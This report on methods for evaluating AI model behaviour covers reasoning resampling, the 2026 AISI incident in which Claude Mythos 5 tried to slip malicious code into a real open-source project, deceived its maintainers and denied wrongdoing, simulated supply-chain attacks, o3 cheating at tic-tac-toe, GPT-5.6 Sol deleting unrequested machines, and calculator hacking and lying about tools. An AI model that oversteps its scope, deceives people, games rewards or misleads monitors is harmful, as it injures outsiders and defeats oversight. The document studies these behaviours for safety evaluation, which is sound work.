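Researchers have often tested reasoning by deleting a step or writing in a new one. Deletion can mislead because reasoning is repetitive. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), interventions on single steps revealed little, apparently because the models could recover the right answer from other steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaced steps and let the model regenerate everything after them. It also found considerable redundancy, though it examined only ten questions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects deletion because removing a step leaves the agent with a history it would not normally encounter.

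Macar and colleagues compared several ways of inserting a sentence that might discourage blackmail, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. Some sentences were written by hand, some came from other models, and some came from the same model in a different run. They also made resampled edits by having the model generate many possible next sentences at the insertion point and keeping those with the intended meaning. They call the resampled edits "on-policy", because the model could plausibly have produced them there, and the others "off-policy".

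The off-policy edits changed the final blackmail rate very little. Resampled edits had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The results were similar in a related whistleblowing scenario and when the researchers inserted the sentences at random positions instead of the most influential ones.

They also had the text immediately around each insertion classified by whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. The table leaves out the second category and adds their results for mathematics problems.

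| Source of inserted sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, hand-written sentences changed the immediate plan almost as often as resampled ones. But the hand-written sentences had little effect on the final outcome, presumably because the models returned to blackmail later. In mathematics, the models ignored hand-written sentences less often than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Resampled edits may therefore not have an advantage in every kind of task.

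The slides attribute the weak effect of off-policy edits to the model treating the new text as "not me" or "not relevant". There is little evidence that models recognise tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detect edits to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the hand-written sentences were too vague. "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything, while one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came directly after the speculation it questioned.

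### What a repeated correction means

In the file-sorting example, the agent marked "budget_final" as a duplicate in 34 of 100 runs, then opened it and removed the mark. This correction is common, but the count doesn't show whether it protects the file. To find out, the evaluators could restart some of these runs from both just before and just after the agent decides to open the file.

If the agent eventually deletes the file in 40% of continuations from the earlier point and 2% from the later one, the decision to open the file clearly matters. If the rate is 2% from both points, there are two likely explanations. The agent may not have been going to delete the file anyway, in which case "let me check this" is only a habit of phrasing. Or the agent may open the file a little later whenever it doesn't do so now. The correction would then be a stable tendency, and removing it once would have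 no visible effect.

Resilience helps to identify the second case, but it isn't enough alone. A model that often writes "Wait, let me double-check" may write it again after every removal, even if nothing depends on it. The evaluators also need to know what happens when the check doesn't return. They could look at continuations in which the agent never opens the file, but those may differ in other ways. A cleaner test would disable the file-opening tool in half of the continuations and compare the deletion rates. If more files are lost without the tool, the repeated check helps to prevent deletions.

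Reading the text is a poor substitute for these tests. Du and colleagues describe two similar sentences from one model's attempt at a geometry problem. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the setup and will check again. This had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. In the second, it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. That sentence led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

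Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the influential steps from the text. Uncertainty in the measurements limited how well any model could score, but even the best model scored far below that limit. Models trained for this task did better on incorrect answers but still did poorly on correct ones.

Some corrections seem to have no effect. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of three open models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the final answer often rose sharply at a single sentence, well before the reasoning ended. This happened after 13–23% of the tokens for Gemma 4 and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The models often questioned and rechecked their answers after that point, but this had little or no influence on the result.

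Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when they altered numbers after the decisive sentence, but in only 61% when they altered numbers up to that sentence and discarded the reasoning after it.

A check that changes nothing in one run may still be useful in others. If the agent opens "budget_final" and finds that it is a duplicate, the check doesn't affect its decision, but the same check saves the file when the contents differ. Before calling a correction a habit, evaluators should test it in cases where there is an error to find. They could put a unique figure in the file and see whether the agent's check catches it.

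Scalena and colleagues compared the wrong answers that gpt-oss-20b considered and then abandoned on a set of mathematics problems. For a typical pair of runs on the same problem, 71% of the distinct wrong answers appeared in both. This overlap suggests that some features of those problems reliably lead the model to make the same mistakes.

### When no single sentence is responsible

The outcome may also depend on many small influences. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They selected 40 questions where the hint worked and, for each, one run in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first part of the reasoning, and generated 100 continuations. As they kept more of the original reasoning,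 the model chose the hinted answer more often, and the increase was usually gradual.

The word "Wait", which often introduces a self-correction, also appeared 30% less often when the prompt included a hint. A correction that recurs under one prompt may therefore be less common under another, even if the new prompt doesn't mention checking.

Du and colleagues ran a similar test with a small Qwen model on moral questions but left the hint in the prompt. Only 15% of the hinted runs contained a sentence that clearly changed the chance of the final answer, compared with 58% of the runs without a hint. The results of the two tests are compatible. When the hint is still present, the answer is often almost certain from the start, so no sentence can make it much more likely. When the hint is removed, the continuations depend on the bias already in the written reasoning, and that bias builds up sentence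 by sentence.

### Similarity, cost and hidden reasoning

Both measures in *Thought Branches* depend on automatically judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A different embedding or threshold could change an idea's measured resilience, and embeddings may treat "delete the archive" and "don't delete the archive" as similar because they share most of their words. Du and colleagues add that when a model nearly always writes the same thing, very few replacements count as different, so the importance estimate becomes unreliable. They also object that KL divergence doesn't show whether a sentence made the outcome more or less likely.

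Their alternative is to subtract the rate before a sentence from the rate after it, as in the archive example. The result shows whether the rate rose or fell, and it needs no measure of similarity. But it is zero for any step that the model would always have taken, so it can't replace resilience for measuring whether an idea keeps returning.

The main limitation that Macar and colleagues acknowledge is the amount of computation required. At 100 continuations per sentence, a run of 200 sentences needs 20,000 continuations. They reduced the computation in a study of how Qwen3-8B judged job applications. They generated 500 runs for each version of a résumé, restarted each run only once from every sentence, and averaged the results over sentences with similar meanings. This method gives the average effect of a type of remark, but little information about any particular run.

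In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of continuations needed to study individual runs of coding agents. They generated eight continuations from every fifth step or so, then concentrated on the places where the chance of success seemed to fall. Because zero successes in eight continuations would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 31%, they used more continuations to confirm the largest drops. They needed 331 continuations per run on average, whereas generating 100 from every step would have taken about 6,100, since runs averaged 61 steps.

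Shen and colleagues applied this method to 47 failed runs of a Qwen agent and used four OpenAI models as judges to identify the first mistake in each. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 66% of the steps the judges named. In some runs it fell in one sudden drop, and in others it declined gradually. They calculated that restarting where a fresh attempt was clearly better than continuing would raise the success rate from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step a judge chose would slightly lower it.

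These figures come from only 21 of the 150 tasks Shen and colleagues tried, because runs of most tasks nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Branching an agent's run also requires the exact state of its files at each step. They could reconstruct this for 70 of 94 runs and dropped the rest.

Many commercial models hide their reasoning, so outsiders can't restart them partway through it. In a January 2026 report on models that cheat at games, Gerson and Aditya restarted the models between actions instead. They told OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to win tic-tac-toe against a very strong program. The model could trade some of its points for a hint or cheat by hacking the game. For four of o3's runs, they generated 20 continuations from before and after each action.

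Early in some runs, o3 tried to read the opposing program's code and received only an error message, but the attempt still made it more likely to cheat later. In another run, o3 moved on to a practice game instead. Among the runs that ended in either a hint or cheating, the share that ended in a hint rose from about 50% to 80% over those three actions. With 20 continuations per point, that rise is only about two standard errors, but the other runs showed the same pattern. GPT-5 did not show the effect.

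o3 learned nothing from the error message, so the action alone doesn't explain why it was more likely to cheat. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning before one failed attempt mentioned wanting to avoid hints in order to maximise the score. Gerson and Aditya suggest that this aim might have led to both the attempt and the cheating, but they couldn't test this by branching on actions alone.

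## Safety tests in which a few runs went out of bounds

In some safety tests, the main finding comes from a few runs. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, in some cases against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to selected customers, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

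### The July 2026 incident

Each agent had to find protected data in a cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. AISI gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that providers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. It listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack but, as OpenAI (2026) notes, did not explicitly tell them how they could use the internet.

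In the most serious run, Mythos 5 mistook an unrelated open-source project for part of the exercise and spent about 34 hours trying to get malicious code into it. It invented people to vouch for the code, sent deceptive messages to the project's maintainers, and denied wrongdoing when a bystander raised the alarm. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Most of the 19 actions were part of this effort.

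### From 122 runs to a rate

Ten of the 122 runs went out of bounds, or 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%. The runs pool seven models, so this isn't the rate for any one of them. AISI states that 43 runs used Mythos 5 and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that both of Sol's out-of-bounds actions occurred in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs out of bounds | Share | 95% interval |
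|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | up to 7% (one-sided) |

If AISI had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs, a rate of 21% would have produced about 26 such runs instead of ten. The other five models had no such runs, but this is weak evidence about each of them, because if each had about nine runs, a true rate of up to 28% would be consistent with no events.

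The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against comparing the two models' counts of 17 and two actions, because AISI has not established that the models faced matching conditions. Counting runs instead of actions prevents one bad run from dominating the comparison, but it doesn't make the conditions match. AISI used two cyber ranges and misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which misled the agent into treating actions beyond the intended scope as the only way to solve the task. If Mythos 5 received more of those prompts than Sol did, that could explain some of the difference.

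The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, along with accounts and instructions for using them, and later agents found and used these. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a Mythos 5 agent had deliberately left its login details in public. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token left by another company's agent, in the run that produced Sol's only entry in the table.

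AISI could restore its own machines for each run, but material that an agent puts on a public website stays there for later agents to find. If this produced a correlation of just 0.1 between the 43 Mythos 5 runs, they would contain about as much information as eight independent runs, and the interval for Mythos 5 would widen from 11–35% to roughly 5–55%. The true correlation is unknown. Evaluators could estimate the effect of the leftover material by comparing runs that started before it appeared with runs that started afterwards, or by checking which agents found it.

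### Simulated attacks in September 2026

AISI later tested models for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. This time the tests ran on a fully simulated internet, so the agents could not reach real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

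The article gives no run counts, and the percentages mean little without them. If each model had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. Larger or unequal numbers fit too. With 48 runs each, the intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, and the gap would be about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 would be much less certain. If those two models had the same true rate, all three attacks would come from the same model about a quarter of the time.

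Astra's rate also depends on details of the test. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still completed attacks occasionally. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A reply of "no" might have produced a much lower rate. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. Evaluators who labelled only completed attacks would miss this difference.

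AISI considers the main limitation to be simulation awareness, in which a model may behave differently because it notices signs of a simulation. The simulated rate could be too high if Astra attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, or too low if it behaved well because it suspected a test.

Other tests give different rates for the same models. In July 2026, AISI measured how often models tried to cheat in its cyber tests, defining cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Sol's other rates are 6.3% for completing a simulated attack and 3% for unauthorised action on the real internet. Averaging Sol's three rates would make no sense because they describe different behaviours in different environments.

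Which of two models behaves worse can even depend on the test. In browsing and office work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, since a model can be more careful in ordinary work and still go further in a hacking exercise with its filters off. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for omitting the independent findings, though OpenAI described them in the accompanying system card.

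### Following up an outlier

Evaluators who want to understand a single alarming run should begin by reading all of it, including the parts before anything went wrong. This can be a lot of work. In an earlier incident, Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions after a faulty setup connected it to the real internet during another hacking exercise. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. AISI has since released Transect, a tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

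Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated, as they often wrote in their reasoning. After a longer investigation, it concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own account. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the run separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

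Next, the evaluators should look for faults in the environment. All four incidents that Anthropic studied happened in tests where the prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The behaviour still happened, but a fault like this changes the conditions under which the evaluators can say it occurs. In AISI's July test, some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended, so misconfigured prompts can't be the whole explanation. Reporting the out-of-bounds rate separately for correct and misconfigured prompts would be most informative.

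Setup errors can also affect runs that all look alike. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes a later AISI test that GPT-6.2 Astra completed in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed in all 11 that were not cut short. But an error had started both models further inside the simulated network than AISI intended, so the results don't show whether the models could have broken in from outside.

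The judge also needs checking, for missed cases as much as for false alarms. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some from runs with internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident. Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any absolute rate from a single automated judge, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient distorts both sides of a comparison similarly.

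Once evaluators have ruled out a fault, they should repeat the whole condition with fresh seeds. They should leave the original run out of the new count, because they chose it for being unusual. They also need enough runs. If the behaviour occurs in 2% of runs on average, a second set of 43 runs has a 42% chance of not containing it, so its absence would not show that the first run was a mistake.

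Researchers usually have to use a simulation to repeat a test of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The rate was roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% rate implies for real systems.

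Restarting a run partway through takes less compute than repeating all of it, but only measures what a model does from that point on. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports on a further analysis, from October 2026, of the July incident. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of continuations, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The 83% rate depends on everything that had already happened in that run. If only one in 43 full runs reached such a point, the attack would begin in about 2% of runs overall. The comparison between models is also limited because the other models were continuing a history that Mythos 5 had written and that they might never have produced.

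Restarting can also show that a model behaved better in one run than it usually would. In another of the incidents, an internal Anthropic model broke into outside systems but stopped once it identified them as real. In most of Anthropic's continuations, the model carried on attacking, so it may have stopped in the original run only by chance. Evaluators who follow up only the alarming runs will miss cases like this.

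### Existence and rate are separate claims

One verified run is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way under some conditions. AISI claims only this about the July incident. It calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" but states that it cannot yet say how likely it is elsewhere. Reporting a rate also requires giving the model and its settings, the prompt, the number of runs, the number of events, an interval, and a reason to believe the runs were independent.

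Anthropic eventually screened about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. Four in 481 million is not a meaningful rate, because most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to reach a real system. The first stage of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts. A useful rate would divide by the number of runs in which the model could have done the same thing.

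People who agree that the behaviour exists still disagree about its importance. Willison (2026), a software developer, found the July attacks entirely unsurprising given the open internet and disabled filters. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly says that people asked an AI system to hack, and it did. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, is more worried because similar behaviour has appeared in models from several companies, even though those companies have strong incentives to prevent it.

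Hobbhahn's argument is good evidence that the July incident was not peculiar to one model, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is outside hacking tests. An evaluator could find out more by giving the same models ordinary tasks in which going out of bounds would also help, and counting how often they do it. Even if the count were zero, the evaluator couldn't conclude that the models stay in bounds everywhere, because, as OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

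### Scoring actions that come near a limit

A count of runs that crossed a limit ignores how close the others came. To measure this, evaluators need a severity scale, which they should fix before reading the runs. Otherwise they may set the boundaries to fit whatever they find. A scale for the file-sorting agent could look like this:

| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Reads, renames or moves a file |
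| 1 | Deletes an exact copy |
| 2 | Deletes a near-copy without comparing the contents |
| 3 | Deletes a draft that has no copy, while the total is still 50 or fewer |
| 4 | Deletes a fifty-first file without asking, or changes the contracts folder |

A score of 4 is a crossing and a score of 3 is a near-limit action. Except for the fifty-first deletion, each action is scored on how defensible it is, regardless of the running total. The scores rank actions, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal, and the step from 3 to 4 may matter far more than the step from 0 to 1. Reporting how many runs reached each score is therefore safer than reporting only an average.

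The judge should score every step, ideally in shuffled order and without seeing how the run ended. A judge that has seen the agent delete the archive may mistake harmless early steps for warning signs. The judge should also see the files and the rules but not the agent's reasons for its action, since those reasons might persuade the judge, as they persuaded Anthropic's monitors.

To look for drift, the evaluators could compare each run's average score in its first third with the average in its last third. This gives one result per run, which they can compare across seeds. If the score rises in 16 of 20 runs and falls in four, chance alone would produce at least 16 rises about 0.6% of the time. Treating 200 steps from each of 20 runs as 4,000 independent observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence, because steps in the same run influence one another.

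A consistent rise may still reflect the order in which the agent encounters easy and doubtful files, so some runs should present the doubtful ones early. If the software stops a run as soon as the agent crosses a limit, the runs in which the agent acted most boldly will be missing from the later averages, and drift will look smaller than it was.

### Evidence of drift within a run

Anthropic measured a form of drift in the run where Mythos 5 published the malicious package. It paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Around action 70, shortly after committing to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and later to nearly zero, although the evidence that the systems were real had been growing.

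The decline was uneven. The agent software twice replaced Mythos 5's older history with a summary, as such software does when a transcript becomes too long. The figure fell to nearly zero after the first summary but jumped to about 40% after the second, so the model's answers seem to depend on what remains in the transcript, not only on how long the run has lasted. The curve also comes from a single run. Asking more questions at each point makes it more precise but doesn't show how often other runs would follow it.

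In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how many of the model's turns came between the reminder and the point where the model continued.

| Turns after the reminder | Continuations in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", meaning that once the model has been carrying out a plan, its own recent actions make it more likely to continue. Anthropic observed the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model's actions from the effect of the reminder's age. The intervening turns also made it look as if the model had already read the reminder and ignored it, which may have encouraged the model to ignore the reminder again. A control with the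 same number of harmless turns after the reminder would help to separate these explanations.

For its own October 2026 follow-up to the July incident, AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test did not reduce the rate of attack, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Mythos 5 often agreed that attacking would be harmful and then attacked. The scope reminder may have had more effect because it gave an instruction rather than a fact, but this is only a guess, since the two experiments also used different incidents.

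### Do near-limit actions predict crossings?

Drift matters most if actions near the limit predict a later crossing. The evidence for this from these incidents is at best suggestive. Mythos 5 wrote at actions 58 to 60 that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated, and it decided on the malicious package within the next few actions. In Gerson and Aditya's tic-tac-toe experiment, o3 was more likely to cheat after it had tried and failed to read the opposing program's code. That experiment comes closer to a test, but it covered only four runs.

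None of these experiments tests the prediction properly, because the researchers started from runs that they already knew were interesting. A fair test would score complete runs, including the uneventful ones, and choose a checkpoint in advance. Suppose evaluators run the file-sorting agent 1,000 times and check each run at step 50, leaving out any that have already crossed a limit. They get the following results:

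| By step 50 | Runs | Later crossed a limit |
|---|---|---|
| At least one near-limit action | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| No near-limit action | 800 | 8 (1%) |

Here a near-limit action would be a useful warning, since runs with one are eight times as likely to cross a limit. It would be a poor basis for stopping runs automatically, because 92% of the runs with a warning never crossed a limit and a third of the crossings came without one. The fixed checkpoint matters because, if the evaluators counted near-limit actions over entire runs, longer runs would have more time for both near-limit actions and crossings, and the two would be associated even if neither predicted the other.

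The same scores can also help estimate the rate of crossings too rare to observe directly, though only with further assumptions. To test prediction, the evaluators need actual crossings. At the overall rate of 2.4% in this example, 100 runs would contain only two or three, so such a test needs either thousands of runs or a task in which crossings are more common.

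## Sampling on real user conversations before release

Before releasing a model, OpenAI uses it to replay real conversations and estimate how often ordinary users will encounter bad behaviour. A hacking exercise with filters off can show what a model might do, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes this method, called Deployment Simulation, and compares its forecasts with what happened after release. OpenAI announced the method in June 2026.

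### One new reply per conversation

The researchers start with recent ChatGPT conversations and automatically remove identifying information. They pick user messages at random and delete the rest of the conversation after each one, including the old model's reply. The candidate model then writes a new reply. A judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labels the reply for each behaviour on a fixed list. The share of replies that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate. A separate automated audit searches for misbehaviour that isn't on the list. After the release, the researchers apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model.

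This method resembles branching, but a different model continues the conversation, and the runs are spread over hundreds of thousands of conversations instead of concentrated on one. Spreading the runs is an efficient way to estimate an average rate over users, as the earlier variance formula implies, but it doesn't measure how much the replies to a single message vary.

If 35 replies in 100,000 show some behaviour, the model might show it every time in 35 of the conversations and never in the others, or 0.035% of the time in all of them. The researchers could distinguish these cases by generating several new replies to each flagged conversation. In the first case, every new reply would show the behaviour, and developers could look for what the 35 conversations have in common. In the second, the new replies would almost never show it.

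Real conversations also contain fewer signs that the model is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, and it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests. But GPT-5.2 had also written the earlier replies in the simulated conversations. A new model that continues an older model's conversation might classify more of them as evaluations.

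### Forecasts compared with later data

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. Of the 20 behaviours on the list, 11 concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine concerned the model's conduct, such as lying about a tool's output or claiming to have finished work it hadn't done.

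Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made before the researchers saw the outcomes, while those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The researchers registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They replaced it on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use, because they had made the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the outcomes the next day.

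The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Four of the 13 predictions were blind forecasts, and all four were correct. OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations where earlier models had misbehaved, predicted the direction correctly in seven of the 13.

With only 13 cases, 12 successes would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 67% to 99%, even if the cases were independent. The comparison also depends heavily on the three cases involving extremist content, where the usual test found no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change. Without those cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and the usual test in seven.

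Predicting the size of a rate is harder. Williams and colleagues express the error as a factor, so a forecast of 10 is wrong by a factor of 1.5 if the true rate is 15 or 6.7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. For GPT-5.4 alone, the researchers' figures give a median of 1.47, with 15 of the 20 forecasts within a factor of two.

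By comparison, simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives a median of 1.53. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this assumption, but it didn't on the measure they registered in advance.

The simulation did better on the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of about 1.5 or more, where its forecasts were closer than the no-change assumption for eight. This comparison favours the simulation, because these behaviours were selected for having changed and an assumption of no change must be wrong about all of them. Still, some of the forecasts were useful. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for five of the 20 behaviours.

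| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer who saw the first forecast before release would have known that lying about tools was likely to triple, but would also have expected fabricated facts to halve, when they actually became more common.

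### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits how training scores it instead of doing what its developers intended. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations over the four releases.

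When researchers retrospectively simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their automated audit found calculator hacking. This suggests that replaying old conversations with a new model can reveal behaviour the old model didn't have. But this is only one success, involving a relatively common behaviour the researchers already knew about, and they describe it as limited evidence.

Calculator hacking also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. The users' messages then came from the right period, so a large gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause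 was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since corrected this difference.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) repeats this check with GPT-5.5 and reports a median error of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. Several of the errors for misaligned conduct were too large to attribute to chance. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. This is encouraging, but an earlier version of the simulation missed about 95% of it, so only data from real use can confirm that the behaviour has gone.

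### Simulated tool results

Agents are harder to replay than chats, because one run may contain hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, and researchers often can't reconstruct everything as it was. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model supply the tool results.

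The test used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 partway through each task, and a separate copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. If the agent asked to run a program, the simulator could run it on a saved copy of the code. For anything outside the code, the simulator could use the original run, a database of earlier tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. The original run also helped the simulator reproduce temporary faults, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour.

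To check realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the real and simulated endings of a task in random order and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows only that one judge couldn't tell the endings apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI used Sol itself as the judge, and the simulated endings passed as real 42% of the time. The newer judge may be better at spotting a simulation, or Sol's runs may be harder to simulate. A convincing result can still be wrong, for example if the simulator reports that a deletion succeeded when the real system would have blocked it. The original run helps least when the new model takes a very different path, which is also when new kinds of misbehaviour seem most likely.

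Comparing simulated rates with real ones is a more direct check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in real use. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use. In one real case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work on one of them.

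OpenAI later simulated GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour.

### Can outsiders do this with public conversations?

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models. Forecasts from these replays were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show less of a behaviour, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

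Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the judge raised the average error for misaligned conduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covered five models and 19 behaviours. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies about as often as in real use, although the conversations were two or three years old. But 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, a much wider range than the averages suggest.

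Forecasts were worst for the six behaviours most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times those for other behaviours. They also report an average factor of 3.6 for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six. The two figures are hard to reconcile, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. Some gap is plausible, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages.

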